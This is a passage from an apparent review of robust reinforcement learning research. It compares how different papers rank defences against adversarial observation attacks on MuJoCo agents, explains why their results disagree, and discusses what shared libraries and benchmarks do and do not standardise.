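| Training runs per method | 8, median agent | 17, median agent | 3, after a search for good settings |
| Episodes per attack | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
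| Environment version | 2 | Unclear | 5 |
| Attacks | Random noise, MAD, PGD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | Random noise, critic, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD |

The environment version in *On the Tension* is unclear. The inventors wrote their code for version 2, but the observation sizes the paper quotes for Ant and Humanoid match version 5.

These are the worst attacked returns, with standard deviations over episodes. A dash means that the paper did not test the defence.

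| Task and defence | Nakanishi and colleagues | *On the Tension* | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA | 1528 ± 353 | 1286 ± 282 | 1129 ± 917 |
| Hopper, RADIAL | – | 993 ± 717 | 859 ± 52 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 1806 ± 665 | – | 869 ± 52 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 1020 ± 134 | – | 615 ± 71 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 1575 ± 410 | 1171 ± 1013 | 596 ± 499 |
| Walker2d, SA | 281 ± 898 | 997 ± 1152 | 401 ± 2097 |
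| Walker2d, RADIAL | – | 426 ± 22 | 543 ± 658 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 2359 ± 1721 | – | 222 ± 1862 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 1625 ± 1791 | – | 1624 ± 1286 |
| Walker2d, WocaR | 3791 ± 1045 | 1064 ± 999 | 185 ± 1907 |
| HalfCheetah, SA | 2839 ± 1492 | 1443 ± 1082 | 3796 ± 92 |
| HalfCheetah, RADIAL | – | 1327 ± 1112 | 4028 ± 533 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 3504 ± 720 | – | 343 ± 470 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 3235 ± 1058 | – | 1934 ± 1098 |
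| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 1566 ± 1081 | 2270 ± 1318 | −89 ± 162 |

The same defence name can refer to different agents in different papers. Nakanishi and colleagues gave every baseline except WocaR a memory of past observations, because WocaR's original code did not support it. They trained SA for 5 million steps, ATLA and PA-ATLA for 10 million and WocaR for 2 million. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps without memory, and left the SA penalty out of every method except SA.

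### Which orderings survive

Many of the gaps are too small to rank even the agents tested. In the next table, ">" marks a gap between neighbours of more than twice its standard error, and "≈" marks a smaller gap. The standard errors include only the variation between episodes.

| Task | Nakanishi and colleagues | *On the Tension* | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA ≈ WocaR ≈ SA > PA-ATLA | SA ≈ WocaR ≈ RADIAL | SA > ATLA > RADIAL > PA-ATLA ≈ WocaR |
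| Walker2d | WocaR > ATLA ≈ PA-ATLA > SA | WocaR ≈ SA > RADIAL | PA-ATLA > RADIAL > SA > ATLA ≈ WocaR |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA ≈ PA-ATLA ≈ SA > WocaR | WocaR > SA ≈ RADIAL | RADIAL > SA > PA-ATLA > ATLA > WocaR |

With 1,000 episodes, even ATLA's ten-point lead over RADIAL on Hopper counts as clear, but it is almost no evidence about which method is better. If the scores of agents trained with one method had a standard deviation of 800 points, as assumed in earlier examples, the gap between two averages of three agents would have a standard error of about 650, so none of the Hopper gaps in the last column would be clear.

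Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every pair of defences that both papers tested:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means complete reversal. Four defences appear in both Nakanishi et al. and Andam et al. on Walker2d, which makes six pairs. Only one pair, PA-ATLA and SA, comes in the same order in both papers, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

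| Task | Nakanishi and Andam, four defences | *On the Tension* and Andam, three defences |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 | 0.33 |
| Walker2d | −0.67 | −1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | −1 |

*On the Tension* shares only two defences, SA and WocaR, with Nakanishi and colleagues, and the two papers rank them in the same order only on Walker2d. A single value of τ is weak evidence with so few defences, because even two random rankings of three defences are exact opposites one time in six.

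Across all the comparisons, 10 of 30 pairs of defences have the same order in both papers. Some of the disagreement is noise, but the rankings still differ when the unclear gaps are removed. Of the 15 pairs with a clear gap in both papers, seven have the same order.

PA-ATLA's lead over SA on Walker2d has the most support. It appears in Sun and colleagues' original comparison (2248 against 1042) and in both later papers that tested the pair. On Hopper, SA beats RADIAL in both papers that include them, and it beats PA-ATLA in the results of Nakanishi and colleagues and of Andam and colleagues.

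Even PA-ATLA's lead depends on the choice of attacks. Nakanishi and colleagues trained about 70 attackers with PPO, the usual algorithm for this, and eight with SAC (four SA-RL and four PA-AD). On Walker2d, the SAC attackers reduced SA's return to 281, while no other attack brought it below 3967. Without the SAC attackers, SA would have ranked first of the four defences instead of last, and PA-ATLA would have come last with 1765. The other two papers reported no SAC attackers, so their SA agents may have a similar undetected weakness.

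The order can also change with the attack budget ε or the training algorithm. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on Walker2d, Andam and colleagues found that SA beat RADIAL at ε = 0.05 (803 against 543) but lost to it at ε = 0.1 (107 against 476). When they trained both defences with A3C instead of PPO, RADIAL scored 1725 and SA 714 under the same attack.

### The reversal on HalfCheetah

WocaR beats RADIAL on HalfCheetah by 943 points in *On the Tension* but loses by 4,117 in Andam and colleagues' results. Chance in the test episodes cannot explain this reversal, because the first gap is nearly four times its standard error and the second is a far larger multiple of its own. Luck in training is also unlikely to explain the second gap. Even with only three agents per method, the scores of agents trained with the same method would need a standard deviation of about 2,500 points for the gap to be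 as small as twice its standard error.

Two separate changes produced the reversal. RADIAL's score was 2,701 points higher in the later paper, and WocaR's was 2,359 points lower. Either change alone would have put RADIAL ahead. The studies differ in at least seven ways that might matter:

| Difference | *On the Tension* | Andam and colleagues | Could it explain the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty in WocaR | Included | Removed | Could explain WocaR's fall but not RADIAL's rise |
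| Code and settings | The inventors' code | New library, new search | Could explain either change |
| RADIAL's training | 4 million steps | 2 million steps | Unlikely, since RADIAL did better with less training |
| Choice of agent | Median of 17 runs | Settings chosen by results under attack | Could explain RADIAL's rise |
| Attack search | Six kinds of attack | 2,328 learned attackers | Could explain WocaR's fall, but hardly RADIAL's rise |
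| Scoring | Mean of 50 episodes | Interquartile mean of 1,000 | No |
| Environment version | Unclear | 5 | Could explain either change, if the versions differ |

The scoring rule can't explain the difference in rankings, because an interquartile mean can differ from the ordinary mean by at most one standard deviation. The ordinary mean would therefore be at least 3495 for Andam and colleagues' RADIAL agent and at most 73 for their WocaR agent.

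WocaR's natural return was 4723 in *On the Tension* and 5666 in the later paper. The later agent ran faster but was far more fragile, as one would expect from removing the SA penalty. RADIAL's natural return instead fell from 4739 to 4054, but the most damaging attack in the later paper lowered it by only 26 points. Its score under Robust Sarsa was also almost the same at ε = 0.05 as at 0.15. A heavier robustness penalty could produce such a slow, steady agent, and so could choosing settings by their results under attack.

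The two tables alone cannot show what caused the reversal, because the studies differ in too many ways. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's companion paper, which put the SA penalty back into WocaR, helps to separate the possible causes. It also settles whether the WocaR scores in the main table were obtained with the penalty. The pseudocode in Andam and colleagues' appendix includes it, but the companion paper lists the same scores as results without it.

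| Defence on HalfCheetah | *On the Tension* | Andam's library | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 1443 | 3796 | +2353 |
| RADIAL | 1327 | 4028 | +2701 |
| WocaR with the SA penalty | 2270 | 4397 | +2127 |

With the penalty restored, WocaR is ahead of RADIAL again, and all three defences score 2,100 to 2,700 points higher than in *On the Tension*. The simplest reading is that something raised every score by a similar amount, while the missing penalty had lowered WocaR's score. The new library, the environment version and the way the agents were chosen could all have contributed to the rise, while the larger attack search should have reduced it.

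Restoring the penalty also raises the rank correlation with *On the Tension* from −1 to 0.33 on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and leaves it at 0.33 on Hopper. The missing penalty is therefore the leading explanation for the reversal. It is not proven, because the WocaR agent with the penalty came from a new training run with its own settings, so the penalty may not be the only thing that changed.

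The penalty does not guarantee a high rank. Nakanishi and colleagues used the WocaR inventors' code, with its penalty, and WocaR still came last of the four older defences they tested on HalfCheetah. Its score of 1566 came from a PA-AD attacker trained with SAC. Without the SAC attackers, it would have scored 2630, close to SA's 2839.

### New defences usually win in their own papers

In nine of the three papers' 11 main task comparisons, the paper's own new defence has the highest return under its worst attack. BAR-PPO comes first on all four of its tasks and Advis on all three. A version of VALT comes first on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but an older defence beats it on Walker2d and Ant. Some wins are narrow. BAR-PPO leads SA by only 54 points on Hopper, which is within the uncertainty from 50 episodes.

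Newer methods may rank higher because they are better. Researchers design them to fix known weaknesses in earlier defences, and a method that did not beat its predecessors would probably not be published. But newer methods may also rank higher because a group knows its own method best, tunes it most carefully and decides when it is ready to publish.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of defence. *On the Tension* reports how BAR-PPO did on HalfCheetah with three weights for its robustness term:

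| Weight | Natural return | Worst attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5133 | 749 |
| 0.3 | 4837 | 3181 |
| 1.0 | 3843 | 3436 |

The main comparison uses a weight of 0.3, which puts BAR-PPO 911 points ahead of WocaR. With a weight of 0.1, BAR-PPO would have come last of the four defences. The choice of 0.3 was reasonable, since it keeps most of the natural return, and the paper also describes tuning the baselines' weights. But a later group that retrained BAR-PPO and chose 0.1 for its higher natural return could conclude that the method hardly works.

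A new paper may also use a stronger training algorithm. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on Hopper, an undefended SAC agent had a worst attacked return of 2979, higher than any defended PPO agent. The best of those, ATLA, scored 1806, and the best version of VALT scored 3212, so undefended SAC accounts for most of VALT's lead over ATLA. On Walker2d, SA scored 281 with PPO and 5180 with SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues included SAC versions of several defences, which are the right comparison for judging what VALT adds. They also tried a SAC version of WocaR, but its training collapsed as the perturbations grew.

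Third-party reruns are a better test of whether defences have improved, because a group introducing VALT wants VALT to win but has little reason to care whether WocaR beats ATLA. If each new defence improved on the last, later ones should usually beat earlier ones. Across Nakanishi and colleagues' results and *On the Tension*, the later of two older defences wins 15 of 27 comparisons, and nine of the 16 with clear gaps. This is little better than chance, although WocaR beats RADIAL on all three tasks in *On the Tension*. Andam and colleagues' results look worse for the later defences, but they are not a fair test because several of the defences were run without the SA penalty.

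PA-ATLA shows how a lead can disappear in a rerun. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, it had a higher worst attacked return than ATLA on all three tasks:

| Task | ATLA, Sun and colleagues | ATLA, Nakanishi and colleagues | PA-ATLA, Sun and colleagues | PA-ATLA, Nakanishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1232 | 1806 | 1529 | 1020 |
| Walker2d | 1224 | 2359 | 2248 | 1625 |
| HalfCheetah | 2576 | 3504 | 3840 | 3235 |

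In the rerun, ATLA's score rose by 574 to 1,135 points, while PA-ATLA's fell by 509 to 623. ATLA then led on every task, but its lead was clear only on Hopper. We would expect this if Sun and colleagues had tuned their own method better than the baseline, or had attacked the baseline harder. But Nakanishi and colleagues may have trained PA-ATLA badly, since they had to tune its attacker themselves but could reuse the published settings for ATLA. In Andam and colleagues' tests, without the SA penalty, PA-ATLA beat ATLA on Walker2d and HalfCheetah but not on Hopper.

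The evidence therefore only weakly supports the idea that the older defences improved steadily from one paper to the next. It does not show that the inventors selected their results unfairly.

### An experiment to isolate the baseline's source

None of these comparisons shows what a group would have found by testing released agents instead of retraining them. SA-PPO on Walker2d would be a good test case. Its two versions had worst attacked returns of 2468 and 2076 in the 2020 paper, but scored between 281 and 997 in the three later papers. The later papers used stronger attacks and newly trained agents, and either change could explain the drop.

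The experiment would compare the released agent with retrained agents of the same method while holding everything else fixed:

1. Download one released SA-PPO agent and record its version, training budget and settings.
2. Train 39 new agents with the original code, settings and environment version, and keep all of them.
3. Give every agent, including the released one, the same attack search, with the same number of attackers, range of settings and training steps.
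4. Score the strongest attacker against each agent again on 1,000 new episodes, using the same list of episode seeds for all the agents.

If the released agent came from the same distribution as the 39 new ones, its score would fall outside their range only 5 per cent of the time. A score above all of them would suggest that its developers had picked a strong agent to release or that the retraining was faulty. A score near the middle would suggest that the released agent was typical of the method and that stronger attacks had caused most of the drop since 2020.

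At Andam and colleagues' rate, the full search of 2,328 attackers would take about 1,380 processor-hours per agent, or more than 55,000 for all 40 agents. A random search with 56 attackers per agent would take about 1,330 processor-hours in total. It might miss the strongest attack on some agents, but it would test the released and retrained agents in the same way.

One released agent is not enough to tell whether the original group's agents were better in general. The group would have to release every agent from its training runs, so that others could compare them with a full set of retrained agents. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, first retraining with a new library in the old environment, then with the same library in version 5 of the environment. For WocaR, they could also train both the old and the new code with and without the SA penalty. Testing those four groups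 of agents with the same attacks and episodes would show how much of WocaR's fall on HalfCheetah came from the missing penalty and how much from the new code.

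## Do shared libraries and benchmarks make comparisons fair?

If every research group used the same code, some possible causes of the reversal on HalfCheetah would disappear, because they would all train WocaR in the same version of the environment and either all include the SA penalty or all omit it. Several groups have published such code since 2024. It removes many accidental differences between papers, but its users still choose how hard to tune each method, how hard to attack it and which agents to report.

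| Source of difference | What shared code can do | What its users still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Provide one version of each method | Which optional parts to switch on |
| Environment | Fix the version and its settings | Which tasks to report |
| Test episodes | Give every agent the same seeds | How many episodes to run |
| Observation scaling | Save it with the agent's weights | Which perturbation budget to test |
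| Scores | Record the return of every episode | Which summary to print |
| Tuning | Store the settings of each run | How many settings to try for each method |
| Attacks | Provide the same attack programs | How long to search against each agent |
| Selection | Save every trained agent | Which agents to keep |

Using a single implementation can also hide mistakes. When groups write their own versions of a defence, they usually make different mistakes, so conflicting scores can reveal them. If everyone used one library with a faulty version of SA-PPO, their papers might all give it the same rank, and readers could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

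### Three benchmarks and what they hold fixed

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark that changes the physics of six MuJoCo tasks, for instance by making a robot's torso heavier. The benchmark tests every agent on the same regular grid of physical settings. The team trained five methods on five of the tasks, with ten seeds per method, and ran five episodes per seed in each setting.

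Even ten seeds were sometimes too few to rank the methods. On HumanoidStandup, in which a robot has to get up from the floor, M2TD3 had a normalised worst-case score of 1.0 ± 3.32. Domain randomisation, which draws new physics for each training episode, scored 0.04 ± 4.1. If the numbers after "±" are standard deviations over the ten seeds, the gap of 0.96 has a standard error of about 1.67.

Which method wins also depends on the summary measure. Averaged over the five tasks, M2TD3 scores 1.0 against domain randomisation's 0.52 in the worst physical setting, but 1.0 against 1.68 in the average setting. Each method wins on the measure it was designed to maximise. Both trained on physics from the test range, while the undefended algorithm, TD3, trained only on the standard physics.

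*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks and lets users disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. Users also choose whether the disturbance is random or adversarial, how often it occurs, and whether it acts during training or only in the test. Two papers could therefore both report Hopper results from this benchmark after running quite different tests. One option uses a large language model to generate the false observation. The strength of that attack presumably depends on the language model, so papers would need to name the model when they report a score.

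RoAd-RL, by Mohan and colleagues, standardises more of the test. Mohan and colleagues trained six agents, one for each pairing of three algorithms with two environments. They combined each agent with observation filters and three attacks: PGD, its single-step version FGSM, and JSMA, which changes only the most influential parts of the observation. They ran each combination for 600 episodes, with 40 episodes for each of three seeds at each of five budgets.

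RoAd-RL's formula for episode seeds gives experiment seeds 0, 1 and 2 separate lists of starts, unless a list runs to more than 10,007 episodes. The formula does not use the attack, the defence or the budget, so if the episode count restarts at each budget, the 600 episodes contain only 120 different starts. Repeating the starts helps when comparing budgets but gives less variety than 600 different starts would. The three seeds control only the test. With one agent per algorithm and environment, the results cannot show how much agents vary between training runs.

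A standardised test can still produce a misleading score. Mohan and colleagues divide each agent's result by the same agent's result without an attack or filter, so a score of 1 means no loss. Their PPO agent on the highway task scores 1.000 under every attack and with every filter, including one that reduces another agent's score to about 0.16. This could mean that the PPO agent is very robust or that it barely uses its observations.

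On the lunar-landing task, the PPO agent's score under attack rises to between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not real robustness, because the agent was weak to begin with. Dividing by a small natural return exaggerates any change. A gain of 50 points would add 0.19 to the score if the natural return were 270, but 2.5 if it were 20.

### RobustRLlib's main comparison

The largest of these projects is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a library of 23 algorithms. Its main comparison includes 20 of them, six standard and 14 robust. Some learn by interacting with the environment ("online"), and others learn from a fixed set of recorded experience ("offline").

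| | RRLS | RoAd-RL | RobustRLlib, main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test changes | Physics | Observations | Mostly physics, with some attacks on actions |
| Training runs per method and task | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Episodes per agent and test condition | 5 | 120 | 20 |
| Test conditions | Grid over three physical parameters | Three attacks at five budgets | 220, half online and half offline |
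| Announced release | Code | Installable package | Code and tutorial |

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mohan and colleagues mention releasing their trained agents. Other groups can rerun the tests, but they would have to train the agents again.

The protocol of Chen and colleagues avoids several problems found in older papers. With one exception, they freeze the agent from the end of each training run, so nobody can pick a lucky moment. All agents play paired episodes with the same evaluation seed. The confidence intervals for groups of methods resample whole training seeds, after averaging each agent's 20 episodes. Scores also use fixed reference points for each task:

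score = 100 · (return − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

A weak agent therefore cannot inflate its own score, as it can when the divisor is its natural return.

Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at all four levels of disturbance. Their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. The lead could shrink this much without robust methods losing a larger share of their score than standard ones. For example, if the robust methods' average fell from 80 to 40 and the standard methods' average fell from 69.7 to 34.9, both groups would have lost half their score.

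Part of the robust methods' lead also comes from the algorithms they are built on. Three offline methods that use generative models score 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but all three build on IQL, a strong standard algorithm. They score only 2.5 points above IQL itself, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Similarly, VALT's lead over older defences came mostly from SAC.

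The main comparison provides little evidence about defences against false observations, because none of its 220 conditions attacks the observation. The library includes ATLA, with and without the SA penalty, but not RADIAL, PA-ATLA or WocaR. A separate set of tests on Hopper includes five observation disturbances. Three are random noise, two are MAD attacks with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, and none uses a learned attacker.

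In these tests, the disturbance a method was meant to handle did not reliably predict where it did best. Among the online methods, ATLA with the SA penalty led under disturbed observations, as its design would suggest, but also under disturbed actions. SAC trained with domain randomisation led under changed physics and under delays. The leaders among the offline methods varied. The library's MAD attack requires a network without memory, but this version of ATLA uses one with memory. It is unclear how Chen and colleagues applied the attack to it, so its lead under disturbed observations needs checking.

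### Where the common protocol makes exceptions

RFQI, an offline method, keeps its original rule of reporting the best checkpoint from a run instead of the last, which could favour it considerably. If the true scores of ten checkpoints varied around the same average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would be about 7.7 points above that average. This is more than the lead of the robust methods at the most severe level. The benefit would be smaller if the rule picked the checkpoint by its undisturbed return, since that checkpoint might not be the best under disturbance. Reporting RFQI's last checkpoint as well would show how much the rule matters.

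ATLA gets about five million training steps, compared with two million for PPO. Chen and colleagues defend this as the pairing ATLA's inventors used in 2021. Keeping that pairing reproduces the published comparison, including its unequal training. Chen and colleagues report that PPO made meaningful progress between one and two million steps, so it might have improved further with five million. Two offline methods, RORL and RAMBO, also get two or three times the usual number of updates on some tasks.

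Even with shared code, a method's settings can switch off the part that makes it distinctive. RAMBO trains a model of the environment to be pessimistic, but on Walker2d the weight of that adversarial term is zero. Its Walker2d score was therefore obtained without its main robustness component, much as Andam and colleagues' WocaR agents lacked the SA penalty. Zero may have been the best setting, but readers can't tell from the method's name in a results table that the term was off.

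Domain randomisation raises a different problem, because its training conditions overlap with the test conditions. On the three locomotion tasks, the SAC agent trains with gravity, body size and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest test uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1, so the agent has trained for that level, but not for the harder tests, which go up to 40 per cent above or below normal. A wider training range would have covered harder tests too, so the choice of range is a tuning decision.

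This overlap is larger in the tests on Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, where Chen and colleagues compare five methods with three training seeds each. PPO and RAMU-PPO train on the normal task, while domain randomisation, ATLA and SPiDR train under randomised conditions. For a humanoid robot, the listed training range includes delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds between choosing an action and carrying it out, and the survival test uses delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. A method trained across the listed range would already have trained on most of the tested delays. PPO and RAMU-PPO could have an advantage on the normal task, because they trained only on it.

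The comparison between PPO and its randomised version should measure the effect of their different training conditions. Such a difference makes a comparison between RAMU-PPO and SPiDR hard to interpret, because RAMU-PPO could perform worse than SPiDR due to its loss function or because it trained under a narrower set of conditions. Training RAMU-PPO under the same randomised conditions as SPiDR would separate these two explanations.

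One result, from a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, is less affected. SPiDR and the randomised version of PPO both succeed in 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR stays within a limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of them, while the randomised PPO never does. Both trained with randomised conditions, but only SPiDR's training took the limit into account.

Equal training budgets are also hard to define. In the Isaac Lab tests, each method gets the same total number of interactions, about 147 million for the humanoid. ATLA's total is split into 750 rounds of two phases each. If one phase trains the attacker, ATLA's agent learns from only half of the interactions. In the main comparison, by contrast, it got more than twice as many interactions as PPO. SPiDR also runs eight extra simulations alongside each environment, which the total appears to leave out.

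### What to save with an agent

An agent's weights are not enough to reproduce its behaviour. On MuJoCo, the network receives normalised observations:

input = (observation − mean) / spread

Suppose a joint's speed is 3, and its speeds in training had a mean of 1 and a spread of 2. The network expects the normalised speed, (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. A tester who loads only the weights and feeds in the raw observation gives it 3, so the agent may stumble even without an attack.

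The advrl library therefore saves several files with each agent. Andam and colleagues list the following:

| Saved file | Contents | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The policy and value networks | Run or attack the agent |
| Environment statistics | Running mean, variance and number of observations | Scale observations and the attack budget correctly |
| Wrappers | The layers of code around the environment | Prepare observations in the same way |
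| Configuration and command | All settings and the exact launch command | Repeat the training run |
| Attack configuration | The agent under attack and the attack's settings | Repeat the attack |
| Seeds | Every random seed used in the evaluation | Replay the same test conditions |
| Episode returns | One return per episode, sorted by seed | Calculate any summary or compare agents in pairs |
| Summary | Mean, median, interquartile mean, spread and extremes | Check the printed table |

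The number of observations matters if someone continues training, because it determines how much weight the old mean gets against new data. Without it, the scaling could jump.

With the episode returns, a reader could answer many questions that published tables leave open, such as whether a reported spread is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether the returns form two clusters. The reader could also calculate the covariance needed for a paired comparison. Andam and colleagues designed these checkpoints to be portable, unlike the older ones.

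The list does not include the weights of learned attackers. Anyone who wants to score the strongest attacker on new episodes, or try it against another agent, would have to save those weights separately or train the attacker again. The files for one agent also cannot show how many others the group trained and discarded. A record of every run would show this, but only if the group published all of it.

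### What image classifiers have that RL agents lack

Image recognition has a benchmark, *RobustBench*, that collects the trained models themselves. In 2021, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described its public leaderboard, with more than 120 evaluations, and a library that let anyone load more than 80 of the models. The organisers run the standard test independently of the people who submit models. They test each model against the type of perturbation it was trained to resist, and mark those that used extra training data.

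The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. The test needs no tuning, but it works reliably only for certain models. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that behave randomly, that give the attacker no useful gradient, or that solve an optimisation problem for each image.

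Even within these limits, one standard attack can miss a weakness. AutoAttack reduced one model's accuracy to 18.5 per cent, but repeating the fourth attack in AutoAttack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4 per cent. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from outside attacks and shows the lowest accuracy found for each model.

A fixed attack suits reinforcement learning less well, partly because the strongest attack varies more between agents. On the lunar-landing task, Mohan and colleagues found that FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN agent, whose normalised score was 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. PGD was far stronger against the SAC agent, which scored 0.590 under PGD and 0.967 under FGSM. Learned attackers add to the problem because their best settings do not transfer between defences.

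Combining attacks is also harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same altered image, so one successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable. An agent under the same attack may fail in one episode and succeed in the next because of chance in the environment. Suppose two attacks each make the agent fail in half of all episodes, independently of each other. Counting an episode as lost if either attack succeeds would give a failure rate of 75 per cent, although each attack alone achieves only 50. A fair test has to average the agent's reward over episodes for each attack, then take the lowest average reward.

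The restrictions on models would also exclude Kumar and colleagues' noise-based defence and any PPO agent that samples its actions during testing. A benchmark for RL agents would need to allow for this randomness and search equally hard for an attacker against each agent, instead of running one fixed attack.

Robust RL research could still adopt the public collection of models, the independent testing and the rule that anyone may submit a stronger attack. The collection needs to be large, because Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become specialised against two classifiers that researchers tested repeatedly. The same could happen if everyone attacked one released SA-PPO agent. Each entry on such a leaderboard is a single trained model, but a ranking of RL defences would need several agents from each method, including those that performed poorly.
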